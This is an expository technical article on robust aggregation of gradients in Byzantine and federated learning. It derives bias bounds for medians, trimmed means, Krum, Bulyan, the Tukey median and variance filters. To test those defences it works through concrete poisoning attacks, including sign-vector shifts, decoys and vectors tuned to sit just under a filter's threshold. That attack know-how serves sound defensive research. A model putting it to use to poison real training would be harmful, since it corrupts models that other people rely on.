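# Robust averaging of high-dimensional gradients: bias bounds that do not grow with dimension, and how implementations lose them

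## What is being averaged, and what an attacker can change

Robust aggregation is the problem of computing something close to the average of many vectors when an attacker may have written some of them. Statisticians call this robust mean estimation. It matters in machine learning because each step of training a neural network averages many vectors, each a long list of numbers, and uses the result to update the model, so anyone who can shift that average can steer the model.

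### Gradients, and where the averaging happens

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list w of d numbers. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on one training example. The gradient of the loss is another list of d numbers, one per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on that example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, does this for a random batch of n examples at a time. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example i and η for the step size. One step is then

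w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) gives the dimension d of these vectors as 2²⁰ to 2⁴⁰ for modern models, or roughly a million to a trillion.

In centralised training, one organisation holds the data and computes all n gradients itself. In federated learning, a term coined by McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, private data stay on people's phones. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to a set of clients, each client computes an update from its own data and returns it, and the server averages the updates and applies the result. In the simplest version the update is a gradient, so the server applies the SGD formula with one client in place of each example. Because the server never sees the data,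 it cannot check that an update was computed from real data.

Plain averaging gives no protection against a client that exploits this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved it in two lines. Let n − 1 clients send honest vectors v₁, …, vₙ₋₁, and let the attacker want the average to equal some vector U. The attacker sends

vₙ = n·U − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁)

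The honest terms cancel in the sum, leaving n·U, and dividing by n gives U. If nine clients each send the number 1 and the attacker wants an average of −5, the tenth client sends −59. This attack works on any weighted sum that gives the attacker's vector a nonzero weight, so fixed weights do not help. An attacker who cannot see the other vectors cannot set the average exactly, but can still move it as far as they like by sending a long enough vector.

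### The problem stated exactly

An aggregator is a rule that turns the n submitted vectors into one vector, which the training program uses in place of the plain average. Start with n honest vectors of d coordinates each. An attacker inspects them, chooses up to εn of them and replaces these with any vectors whatever, where the corrupted fraction ε is below one half. The aggregator f receives the resulting set Y, with no marks to show which vectors are which. Its bias is a Euclidean distance:

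bias = ‖ f(Y) − (average of the honest vectors) ‖

A guarantee for an aggregator is an upper bound on the bias that holds for every set Y the attacker could have produced. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls this setting the strong contamination model. In an older, milder model from the statistician Peter Huber, the attacker cannot see the honest vectors and can only add bad ones.

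Sources differ slightly on what counts as the honest average. Choudhary and colleagues measure error from the mean of all n original vectors, including those the attacker later overwrote. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, measure it from the mean of the vectors the attacker left alone, which is what "honest average" means from here on. These two means are close, because dropping a fraction ε of a set of vectors moves its mean in any direction by at most √(ε/(1−ε)) standard deviations, or one third of a standard deviation at ε = 0.1. Diakonikolas and Kane measure error from the mean of the distribution that the honest vectors come from, which adds a sampling error of order √(d/n) that exists even without an attacker.

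Distance is a sensible measure of harm because a bias shorter than the honest average gradient keeps the aggregator's output within 90 degrees of that gradient, so a small enough step still lowers the loss. An attacker who can produce a longer bias can make the step point in a direction that raises the loss.

Researchers call this setting "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) described unreliable computers as generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. A Byzantine component may do anything. Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to gradient descent, with Byzantine workers that know the aggregator, see the vectors that the others propose, and collude. The definition also covers accidents, such as a stalled machine or a client with badly skewed data, because a limit that holds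 for the worst possible vectors also holds for the ones accidents produce.

### Variance along a direction

No aggregator can limit the bias without some assumption about the honest vectors. Suppose 95 per cent of the submitted values are 0 and 5 per cent are 1,000. The honest average is 50 if everyone was honest, but 0 if an attacker submitted the 1,000s. The submissions are identical either way, so no rule can be right in both cases, and replacing 1,000 with a million makes the unavoidable error a thousand times larger. Guarantees therefore usually assume a limit on how widely the honest vectors spread, and they bound the bias by a multiple of that spread.

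The spread of vectors with many coordinates depends on the direction in which it is measured. Projecting a vector x onto a direction v, which is a vector of length 1, gives the number v·x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The variance along v is the variance of these numbers across all the vectors.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this behaves. Picture a cloud of points on a sheet of paper in the shape of a cigar, tilted at 45 degrees and three times as long as it is wide, with a standard deviation of 3 along the cigar and 1 across it. The variances in those directions are 9 and 1. Someone who looks only at the horizontal coordinate finds a variance of 5, and someone who looks only at the vertical coordinate also finds 5. Neither number shows the long axis. It becomes visible only with a further quantity, the covariance, which records how far the two coordinates rise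 and fall together and which here equals 4. The covariance matrix Σ is the table that holds all of these:

| | horizontal | vertical |
|---|---|---|
| horizontal | 5 | 4 |
| vertical | 4 | 5 |

This table gives the variance along any unit direction v as vᵀΣv. The variance is (5 + 4 + 4 + 5)/2 = 9 along the cigar, in the direction (1, 1)/√2, and (5 − 4 − 4 + 5)/2 = 1 across it, in the direction (1, −1)/√2.

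The direction with the largest variance is the leading direction (in linear algebra, the top eigenvector of Σ), and the variance along it is the spectral norm ‖Σ‖, here 9. Its square root, 3, is in the same units as the bias, so guarantees are stated as multiples of √‖Σ‖. The diagonal entries of Σ add up to the total variance, 10, which is also the average squared distance of a point from the centre. The total variance divided by the spectral norm is the effective rank, which measures how many directions have comparable variance. For the cigar it is 10/9, so the cloud is nearly a line. A round cloud in d dimensions has effective rank d.

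### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

A malicious client in federated learning can send any vector of d numbers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies this as model poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples and the trainer computes their gradients correctly, so the attacker can produce only vectors that are the gradient of some example.

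Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, measured how much weaker an attacker is when it can submit only training data instead of writing gradient vectors directly. They used colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a poisoner could set 3,072 numbers per image, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. They took three known gradient attacks and searched for images whose gradients would imitate them. When the attacker wrote 1 per cent of the vectors directly, all three attacks held a network trained with plain averaging at about 10 per cent accuracy, which is guessing level for ten classes. When the attacker could submit only images, at the same share, two of the attacks only slowed training slightly. The third, Little is Enough, ruined three training runs out of four. It shifts every coordinate by a chosen number of standard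 deviations, so that no single coordinate looks strange. Against Adam, a training method that rescales the averaged gradient, the poisoned images could only slow training, while directly written vectors were as destructive as before.

Data poisoning is therefore a weaker attack that can sometimes reach the same worst outcome. The experiment favoured the poisoner, who knew the model's weights and could make new images at every training step, which someone who plants pictures on a website once cannot do. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that data poisoning can reproduce every gradient attack in personalised federated learning, where each participant gets their own model, provided that enough honest data from a participant reliably yields a nearly correct model. Bouaziz and colleagues interpret the established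 equivalence as applying to convex problems, those whose loss has a single valley, which excludes neural networks. The dispute matters little for choosing an aggregator, because a guarantee against arbitrary vectors covers both kinds of attack.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. In the terms of Choudhary and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge sees every honest vector before writing the corrupted ones. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the vectors of the clients they control and has to estimate the honest average from those. Proofs of robustness assume full knowledge, since a limit that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one. An attack that succeeds with partial knowledge is more worrying than one that needs full knowledge. Lee and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything except the random numbers that the aggregator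 draws while it runs.

Untargeted poisoning tries to make the model useless on all inputs. NIST notes that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals it, though perhaps late. Targeted poisoning tries to produce wrong answers on a few chosen inputs. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, did this by altering only the training data. Barely visible changes to a small share of the images in ImageNet, a large standard collection, made networks trained on it from scratch misclassify a chosen, unaltered test image. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and leaves its behaviour otherwise normal. A limit on bias applies equally to all three, because it restricts how far the attacker can move the average, whatever the aim.

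### A running example in 10,000 dimensions

In this example, the honest vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction, with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. This ε is higher than the 1 to 5 per cent of training samples that Lee and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider fairly practical to poison, and half the 20 per cent at which they also test. The covariance matrix is the identity, so its spectral norm is 1 and its effective rank is 10,000. We assume n is much larger than d, so that the measured variances are also close to 1, although real servers often have far fewer vectors than coordinates. We measure every vector from the honest average, which puts that average at the origin.

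The squared length of an honest vector is a sum of 10,000 squared coordinates, each of which is 1 on average. The length is therefore close to √10,000 = 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Practically every honest point lies in a thin shell at distance 100 from the center, whereas in two dimensions most points in a round Gaussian cloud lie near the center.

The attacker picks a list s of 10,000 signs, each +1 or −1. Dividing s by 100 gives a direction v of length 1, and the attacker places all the corrupted vectors at distance 100 along v. These vectors have length 100, the same as the honest ones, and their coordinates are all +1 or −1, one standard deviation from the honest average. Little is Enough uses this construction. If the attacker had moved the same distance along a single coordinate axis, that coordinate would have been 100, where honest values seldom exceed 4, and even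 the simplest check would have caught it.

Checks on distance fail too. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins with a pruning step that compares all pairs of vectors and discards any vector too far from too many others. Here two honest vectors lie about 141 apart, and so do an honest vector and a corrupted one, so any cut-off loose enough to keep the honest vectors also keeps the corrupted ones. The corrupted vectors are identical only to keep the arithmetic simple. To evade a check for duplicates, the attacker could place each one 99.5 along v and add random noise of length 10, which leaves its length at 100 and keeps almost all of the effect.

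That effect is easy to compute. The plain average is 0.9 times the honest average, which is zero, plus 0.1 times a vector of length 100:

bias = ε · √d = 0.1 · 100 = 10

Each coordinate of the average has moved by 0.1, so across 10,000 coordinates the average has moved a distance of √(10,000 · 0.01) = 10, ten times the standard deviation of the honest vectors in any direction. With a million coordinates, the same attack moves the average by 100. Some aggregators avoid this growth with the dimension d, but Choudhary and colleagues found an attack that defeats the usual way of running them on large models.

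The corrupted vectors do damage only because they point in the same direction. If each had length 100 but its own random direction, they would largely cancel in the average, and the server could not distinguish them from honest vectors but would not need to. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that, in practice, a defender needs to find only the outliers that together shift the average, not every outlier. In the example, projecting onto v would expose the corrupted vectors, because they all fall at 100 while nearly all honest vectors fall between −4 and 4. But the server does not know v, which the attacker could have chosen from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists of signs.

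## Choosing an aggregator by its bias bound

In the running example, the attacker placed a tenth of the vectors at distance 100 along a direction v unknown to the server, which moved the plain average by 10. The simplest robust aggregators, which do not search for v, either take a median or trim extreme values in each coordinate separately, or use the distances between the submitted vectors.

### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

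The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n submitted values in each coordinate and joins the d medians into one vector. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed gradient descent with both. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires its user to assume an upper limit on the corrupted fraction ε, because β must be at least ε.

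The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the submitted vectors. If each vector pulled on a point with the same force regardless of distance, the pulls would cancel at the geometric median.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the n submitted vectors unchanged. If f vectors may be corrupted, Krum scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the vector with the lowest score.

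For the coordinate-wise median, the running example takes one line of arithmetic. In each coordinate, 90 per cent of the values follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the other 10 per cent sit at +1 (or at −1, which gives the mirror image). Half of all values lie below the median m, and all of those are honest, so

0.9 · Φ(m) = 0.5

where Φ(m) is the share of a bell curve that lies below m. This gives Φ(m) = 0.556 and m = 0.14. Across 10,000 coordinates, the median has moved √(10,000 · 0.14²) = 14, further than the plain average. Similar arithmetic covers the other rules. The last column of the table shows what happens if the attacker instead sends the corrupted vectors out along v without limit.

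| Aggregator | Bias, corrupted vectors at distance 100 | Bias, corrupted vectors arbitrarily far out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | no limit |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 12.5 | 21 |
| Geometric median | 11 | 11 |
| Krum | 100 | about 100 |

Unlike the plain average, the robust rules limit the damage an attacker can do, but a careful attacker can still do a lot. The trimmed mean does worse against distant vectors because it removes all of them from one end and an equal number of honest values from the other.

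Krum picks a corrupted vector here because the corrupted vectors lie close to one another, which lowers their scores. Every honest vector also lies at distance 100 from the average, so picking one would give an equally large error. But that error would be in a random direction, and such errors tend to cancel over many training steps. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) reports that keeping a single gradient slows training by up to a factor of n even when nobody attacks.

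The coordinate-wise rules work well against a crude attack. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines, 5 per cent of which had wrong labels (every 0 became a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on). Accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent with plain averaging, but only to 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean. The attack was crude because those machines computed ordinary gradients from bad data, not gradients designed to exploit the aggregator.

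### How √ε per coordinate becomes √(εd)

Choudhary and colleagues list a worst-case bias of order √(εd) · √‖Σ‖ for the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The source of this bias is easiest to see in the trimmed mean.

Take a single coordinate in which the honest values have variance σ², and trim a fraction 2ε from each end. If a corrupted value survives near the top, at least 2εn values lie above it, and at least εn of those are honest. Suppose the surviving value is a distance t above the honest mean. Then at least εn honest values are more than t away, and they alone contribute εt² or more to the variance. So εt² ≤ σ², which means t ≤ σ/√ε. At most εn corrupted values survive, each within σ/√ε of the mean, and for small ε they shift the average by roughly

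ε · σ/√ε = √ε · σ

Trimming also discards some honest values, up to a fraction of about 4ε, which adds a shift of the same order. In *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) proved a bound of this form for a variant that moves extreme values to a cut-off instead of deleting them. The bound holds, up to a sampling error, for every distribution with finite variance.

Now put the coordinates together. If coordinate j has variance σⱼ² and shifts by at most c√ε · σⱼ, for some constant c, then

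bias ≤ c√ε · √(σ₁² + … + σ_d²) ≤ c√(εd) · √‖Σ‖

The second step holds because no coordinate has a larger variance than the leading direction. An attacker can shift all d coordinates at once, since every corrupted vector has an entry in each. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), both coordinate-wise rules necessarily have an error of order √(εd) when only the covariance is bounded.

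The running example gave 14, while √(εd) is about 32. An attacker can shift a coordinate by √ε standard deviations only if the honest data contain rare, very distant values to hide among. Gaussian data contain hardly any, so the shift per coordinate is of order ε. Diakonikolas and Kane give ε√d as the error an attacker can cause in either the coordinate-wise or the geometric median of Gaussian data. Gaussian data therefore improve the dependence on ε but do not remove the factor √d.

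The listed bound understates the medians' error on skewed data, where the median differs from the mean even with no attacker present. If 60 per cent of the values are 0 and 40 per cent are 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4, which is 0.8 standard deviations away. Yin and colleagues therefore add an assumption that limits how skewed each coordinate can be. In their setting, each machine averages the gradients of k examples before sending the result, which reduces the skew, and the remaining error from skewness falls as 1/k. They call their error rates optimal in the corrupted fraction and the amount of data, but say the dependence on d may not be. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) argues for using the coordinate-wise rules anyway, because they are simple and fast and perform well in low dimensions.

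### The best bound possible

A dimension-independent bound has the form

bias ≤ C · √ε · √‖Σ‖

where C is a constant that does not involve d. In the running example √ε · √‖Σ‖ is 0.32, and it would still be 0.32 with a million coordinates.

No aggregator can improve on √ε if the only assumption is that the variance is at most σ². The proof uses two situations that the server cannot distinguish. Suppose the server receives n numbers, of which (1 − ε)n are 0 and εn are σ/√ε.

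- Perhaps every honest number was 0 and the attacker wrote the rest. The honest average is then 0, and the honest variance is 0.
- Perhaps nobody attacked. The honest average is then ε · σ/√ε = √ε · σ, and the variance is (1 − ε)σ², which is also within the limit.

The aggregator receives the same numbers in both cases, so it returns the same output. The two honest averages are √ε · σ apart, so the output must differ from at least one of them by √ε · σ / 2 or more. At ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, this unavoidable error is 0.16. The same construction works for vectors along a single direction, with σ² = ‖Σ‖. The earlier example of zeros and 1,000s works the same way, except that here the variance limit stops the attacker from replacing 1,000 with a million.

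A stronger assumption about the honest vectors can lower this floor, but collecting more vectors or using a better algorithm cannot. Diakonikolas and Kane put the floor at order ε for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, and at order ε√(log(1/ε)) for the wider class of distributions whose tails are as thin as a Gaussian's.

Bounds of this kind describe how the bias grows but leave the constant unspecified, which can matter a good deal in practice. Lugosi and Mendelson's one-dimensional estimator sets its cut-offs at least 8ε of the way in from each end of the sorted data, and the theorem needs ε below one sixteenth. At ε = 0.1 the cut-offs would be at least 80 per cent of the way in from each end, so the theorem does not apply.

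### Searching every direction

The Tukey median extends the median to many dimensions by considering all directions instead of only the coordinate axes. Any hyperplane (a line in two dimensions) through a candidate point divides the data into two sides. The point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any such hyperplane leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the deepest point, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

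For Gaussian data the bound follows in three steps, in an argument that Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, give for symmetric distributions in general:

1. Every cut through the true centre leaves half of the honest data on each side. Replacing a fraction ε of the data changes any share by at most ε, so the centre still has depth at least 1/2 − ε in the corrupted data.
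2. The Tukey median is the deepest point of the corrupted data, so its depth there is also at least 1/2 − ε. Undoing the corruption costs at most another ε, so its depth in the honest data is at least 1/2 − 2ε.
3. A point at distance t from the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1 has depth 1 − Φ(t), because the attacker cannot change how thin the honest data are beyond it. Hence Φ(t) ≤ 1/2 + 2ε.

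At ε = 0.1 this gives t ≤ 0.52. The bound does not depend on dimension, so it is the same in 10 coordinates as in 10,000, where the coordinate-wise median was off by 14.

Step 1 depends on symmetry, because bounded variance alone does not guarantee the √ε · √‖Σ‖ bound that Choudhary and colleagues list for the Tukey median. Zhu and colleagues show that, for symmetric distributions in three or more dimensions, an attacker who can replace a quarter of the data can move the Tukey median arbitrarily far. In their example, four equal groups of points sit at the corners of a square. The attacker lifts one corner out of the plane, which turns the square into a tetrahedron. Every point inside it has depth 1/4, including points next to the lifted corner, so all of them are Tukey medians, and the attacker can lift the corner to any height. Without symmetry, replacing as little as 1/(d+1) of the data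 can be enough, which is one vector in 10,001 in the running example.

Lugosi and Mendelson's multivariate estimator does not need the symmetry assumption. For every direction, it computes a trimmed mean of the projected vectors and keeps only the points whose projection lies close to that value. The points kept for each direction form a slab, and the estimator returns any point that lies in all the slabs. The slabs' width parameter starts from the smallest value at which they all share a point. For every distribution with a covariance matrix, the attack adds error of order √ε · √‖Σ‖, which matches the lower bound.

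The obstacle is computing time. Finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in d. Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator takes time exponential in d if run as written. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a faster version for Gaussian data that checks a finite grid of directions, but the grid still has on the order of 2^d directions, and 2^d has 3,011 digits when d = 10,000. Filters reach the same order of bias in polynomial time because in each round they examine only the leading direction of the current vectors.

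### What "dimension-independent" leaves out

The bound is a multiple of √‖Σ‖. The multiplier does not depend on d, but ‖Σ‖ may, as Choudhary and colleagues note. Suppose that all 10,000 coordinates of an honest vector are copies of one random number with variance 1. Each coordinate looks the same as in the running example, but all the variation lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/100, where the variance is 10,000. Then √‖Σ‖ is 100, and a dimension-independent bound allows a bias of about 32, as much as the coordinate-wise bound does.

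The derivation of the coordinate-wise bound shows how large the advantage is in general. Before its last step it read c√ε times the square root of the total variance. The dimension-independent bound has √‖Σ‖ in that place. Leaving constants aside, the ratio of the two is

√(total variance / ‖Σ‖) = √(effective rank)

This factor is √10,000 = 100 for the round cloud of the running example, 1 for the copied coordinates, and 1.05 for the tilted cigar of the previous section. The often-quoted √d is therefore the worst case, which arises when the honest vectors vary equally in all directions. If gradients with a million coordinates have an effective rank of 100, a strong aggregator improves the bound by a factor of 10 rather than the worst-case 1,000.

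The full advantage survives, for example, in linear regression with inputs of independent random signs and noisy outputs. Yin and colleagues calculate the total variance of its gradients as (d − 1)D² + ds², where D is the distance of the current parameters from the correct ones and s² is the variance of the noise. Working out the full covariance matrix for the same model gives a spectral norm of at most 2D² + s², which does not contain d. The effective rank is therefore at least (d − 1)/2. The gradients of a deep network are not guaranteed to behave this way, so anyone choosing an aggregator for its √d advantage should measure the effective rank first.

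The number of vectors, n, also matters. Lugosi and Mendelson's bound is measured from the mean of the underlying distribution, so it includes the sampling error, which is here of order √(total variance / n). With an effective rank of 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the attack term exceeds the sampling error only when n is above roughly 100,000. Too few vectors also inflate the measured ‖Σ‖, which raises the bound on the bias.

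### Rules that converge to a bad model

Much of the early work on Byzantine training aimed for a different guarantee, which does not bound the bias. It required that an aggregator's expected output stay within a fixed angle of the true gradient and that the output not vary too much. Training then converges to parameters where the gradient is zero, but a neural network has many such points, and some of them are useless models. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that an attacker can steer training to a useless model without violating the guarantee.

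Their attack exploits the fact that honest gradients differ slightly in every coordinate, and over d coordinates these differences add up to a distance of order √d. The attacker takes the average of the honest gradients, adds a large number γ to one coordinate, and submits copies of the result. In the running example, γ = 100 puts the corrupted vector about 141 from every honest one, the same distance as between two honest vectors. The largest γ that Krum and similar rules accept grows at least like √d. A coordinate-wise median would easily stop this attack.

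El Mhamdi and colleagues tried the attack on a digit classifier with about 80,000 parameters, using 30 honest and 27 corrupted workers. The attack lasted only for the first 50 rounds of training. With Krum, and with a rule that returns the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to the others, the network had still not recovered after 1,000 rounds. Nearly half the workers were corrupted, an extreme case, but both rules also failed with 9 corrupted workers out of 39 at the higher of two step sizes. At a fifth of that step size, both rules withstood the attack, but training was slower.

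Their remedy, Bulyan, combines selection by distance with filtering in each coordinate. It first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen vector to a selected set, until the set contains n − 2f vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. This requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so Bulyan tolerates corruption in slightly less than a quarter of the vectors. With 9 corrupted workers out of 39, it matched the accuracy of averaging the honest gradients alone, on the digits and on a set of small colour photographs.

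Bulyan guarantees that each coordinate of its output lies, in expectation, within order σ/√d of the corresponding coordinate of any honest gradient. The proof divides σ by √d, which assumes that the variance is spread about evenly across coordinates. The factor 1/√d can mislead, because σ² bounds the total variance over all coordinates. In the running example, σ is 100 and d is 10,000, so σ/√d is 1, an ordinary standard deviation in one coordinate. An output that is off by one standard deviation in every coordinate satisfies the guarantee and has a bias of 100. The guarantee also contains no ε, so it does not tighten when fewer vectors are corrupted.

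The attack along v therefore succeeds. The corrupted vectors lie close together, so Krum selects all of them, and they make up an eighth of the selected set. Their coordinates are all +1, well inside the range that the second stage averages. The output moves by about 0.27 per coordinate, or 27 in total, nearly twice as far as the coordinate-wise median does.

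## Running a variance filter step by step

If corrupted vectors move the average far in some direction, they also raise the variance in that direction. A filter uses this fact to identify suspect vectors and to determine when the current average is accurate enough to return.

### Why a shifted average shows up as variance

Suppose a fraction ε of the vectors is corrupted and moves the average a distance b away from the honest average, along a direction v. Measured from the honest average, the honest projections onto v cancel out, so the corrupted vectors alone must account for the shift. They therefore lie at b/ε along v on average. The mean of some squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so their squared projections average at least (b/ε)². Since they make up a fraction ε of the set, they add at least

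ε · (b/ε)² = b²/ε

to the mean squared distance from the honest average along v.

The server does not know the honest average, so it measures variance around the average of everything it received. That point lies b from the honest average and b/ε − b from the average of the corrupted vectors. Adding up both groups' contributions gives an exact formula:

variance along v = (1 − ε) · (honest variance) + ε · (corrupted variance) + (1 − ε) · b²/ε

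Here each group's variance is measured around its own average. In the running example, where b is 10, the total variance along v is 0.9 + 0 + 900, or about 901. In directions perpendicular to v, the variance is below 1. The leading direction is therefore v, so computing it reveals the attack, which could not be seen from the vectors' lengths. The random noise that evades a check for duplicates barely helps the attacker, since it lowers the variance along v only to 892.

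The formula also works in reverse. Suppose the variance is at most ξ in every direction. It is then at most ξ in the direction of the shift, and dropping the two group variances, which cannot be negative, leaves

b ≤ √(ε · ξ / (1 − ε))

With ε = 0.1 and ξ = 3, the shift is at most 0.58 in any dimension. The server can check this bound without knowing which vectors are corrupted. The bound also explains why a filter can keep harmless outliers. Corrupted vectors that point in random directions leave the variance near 1 in every direction, so the filter correctly includes them all in the average it returns.

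### Stability

A filter inevitably discards some honest vectors along with the corrupted ones, and the average of the honest vectors that remain might lie somewhere else. Stability is the condition that rules this out. Diakonikolas and Kane define it for honest vectors scaled to have variance 1 in every direction. A set is (ε, δ)-stable around a centre μ if the following holds for every unit direction v, no matter which vectors someone deletes, up to a fraction ε of the set:

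- the average of v·(x − μ) over the remaining vectors x is between −δ and δ;
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

The worst deletions cut off the tails. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1, removing the highest tenth of the values moves the mean by 0.195, and removing the tenth farthest from the centre lowers the mean square from 1 to 0.62. Both changes are within the limits for δ = 0.2, so given enough vectors, the honest data in the running example are (0.1, 0.2)-stable.

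The number of vectors needed grows with the dimension, because the conditions must hold in all directions at once. For data with tails as thin as a Gaussian's, Diakonikolas and Kane put the number at order d/ε², and δ is then of order ε√(log(1/ε)). If the variance is bounded but the tails may be heavy, about d/ε vectors suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and δ is of order √ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the running example needs a million vectors in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

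For thin-tailed data, stability improves the certificate. The derivation above dropped the honest variance, but the server can subtract it if it is known to stay near 1 after any small deletion. When the largest variance is 1 + λ, the bias is at most a constant times δ + √(ελ). As the excess λ disappears, the bias falls to order δ, which is better than √ε. The server must know what the honest variance should be to measure the excess. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, an earlier result suggests that efficient algorithms cannot improve on ε√(log(1/ε)) in the strong contamination model. The result covers statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through estimated averages.

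### The procedure

The filter gives every vector a weight of 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the weighted average m and the leading direction v.
2. If the variance along v is at most the threshold ξ, return m.
3. Otherwise give each vector xᵢ the score τᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − m))², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Multiply the weight of each vector by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, where τₘₐₓ is the highest score of any vector that still has weight, and go back to step 1.

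The vector with the highest score loses all its weight, so at least one vector drops out in every round and the loop must end.

The filter is correct because the corrupted vectors lose more weight than the honest ones in every round. Each vector loses weight in proportion to its weighted score, so it is enough to show that the honest vectors hold less than half of the total score. Let V be the variance along v. By definition, V is the average score over the whole set. An honest vector's score comes partly from the honest spread, which averages at most ‖Σ‖, and partly from the distance between the honest average and m. By the certificate, the square of that distance is at most εV/(1 − ε). The honest vectors are a fraction 1 − ε of the set, so they contribute at most

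(1 − ε) · ‖Σ‖ + ε · V

to V. At ε = 0.1 this is less than half of V whenever V exceeds 2.25 · ‖Σ‖.

The total weight shrinks in later rounds. The corrupted vectors can lose at most εn and the honest ones lose less than that, so at least (1 − 2ε)n remains and the corrupted share never rises above ε. Repeating the calculation with the smaller total raises the required threshold to 2.8 · ‖Σ‖. A threshold of 3 · ‖Σ‖ is therefore high enough at ε = 0.1, though setting it in practice requires an estimate of ‖Σ‖.

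When the filter stops, the honest vectors have lost at most a ninth of their weight, which moves their average by at most 0.35 · √‖Σ‖. Under the certificate, the remaining corrupted weight adds at most 0.58 · √‖Σ‖, so the final bias is at most 0.93 · √‖Σ‖ in any dimension. Both parts shrink in proportion to √ε when ε is small, which matches the lower bound for data with bounded variance. The argument uses the measured variance of the honest vectors, so it holds even when n is smaller than d, but ‖Σ‖ is then larger.

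In the running example, the first average m lies at 10 along v. The corrupted vectors lie 90 beyond it and score 8,100 each, while honest vectors score 101 on average. The corrupted vectors make up a tenth of the set but account for 90 per cent of the total score. They all share the highest score, so they lose all their weight in the first round, while the honest vectors lose about 1.2 per cent of theirs. The new average is 0.0025 from the average of the honest vectors, and the filter stops at the next check.

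An attacker who knows the threshold is 3 would instead place the corrupted vectors at 4.8 along v and add perpendicular noise to bring their length up to 100. The variance along v is then just under 3, so the filter removes nothing, and the bias is 0.48. The guarantee only limits the bias that such an attack can cause.

### Deleting vectors instead of down-weighting them

Many implementations delete vectors outright. A fixed cut-off is safe if the server knows how thin the tails of the honest data are. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane look for a distance beyond which there are far more vectors than a Gaussian allows, and delete everything past it. Fewer than a third of the deleted vectors are honest. If the honest data have only bounded variance, they may also include distant vectors, so the server cannot make this comparison.

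The alternative is to delete each vector with probability τᵢ/τₘₐₓ. This removes the same expected weight as down-weighting, but an unlucky run could delete too many honest vectors. Diakonikolas and Kane control this risk by counting the honest vectors that are missing plus the corrupted vectors that are present. The count starts at 2εn, since the attacker replaced εn honest vectors with corrupted ones. It cannot be negative, and its expected value never rises from one round to the next, so the chance that it ever triples is at most one in three. With probability at least 2/3, then, it stays below 6εn. At ε = 0.1 that is 60 per cent of all the vectors, so the argument is useful only for much smaller ε. Deleting vectors independently of one another makes the chance of failure shrink exponentially in εn.

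Diakonikolas and Kane report that random deletion usually finishes within a small constant number of rounds on real poisoned datasets, whereas down-weighting may need as many as εn rounds. They suggest drawing one random cut-off between 0 and τₘₐₓ in each round and deleting every vector that scores above it. This gives each vector the same chance of deletion as before and removes many distant vectors at once.

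### Why the direction must be recomputed

The leading direction can differ from the direction of the shift. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) describes an attack that uses decoys to separate the two. In the running example, the attacker could put 0.5 per cent of the vectors at +100 along some direction e and another 0.5 per cent at −100. These decoys cancel out in the average but raise the variance along e to 101. The attacker then puts the remaining 9 per cent at distance 30 along a perpendicular direction u. This moves the average by 2.7 along u but raises the variance there only to 75, so e is still the leading direction.

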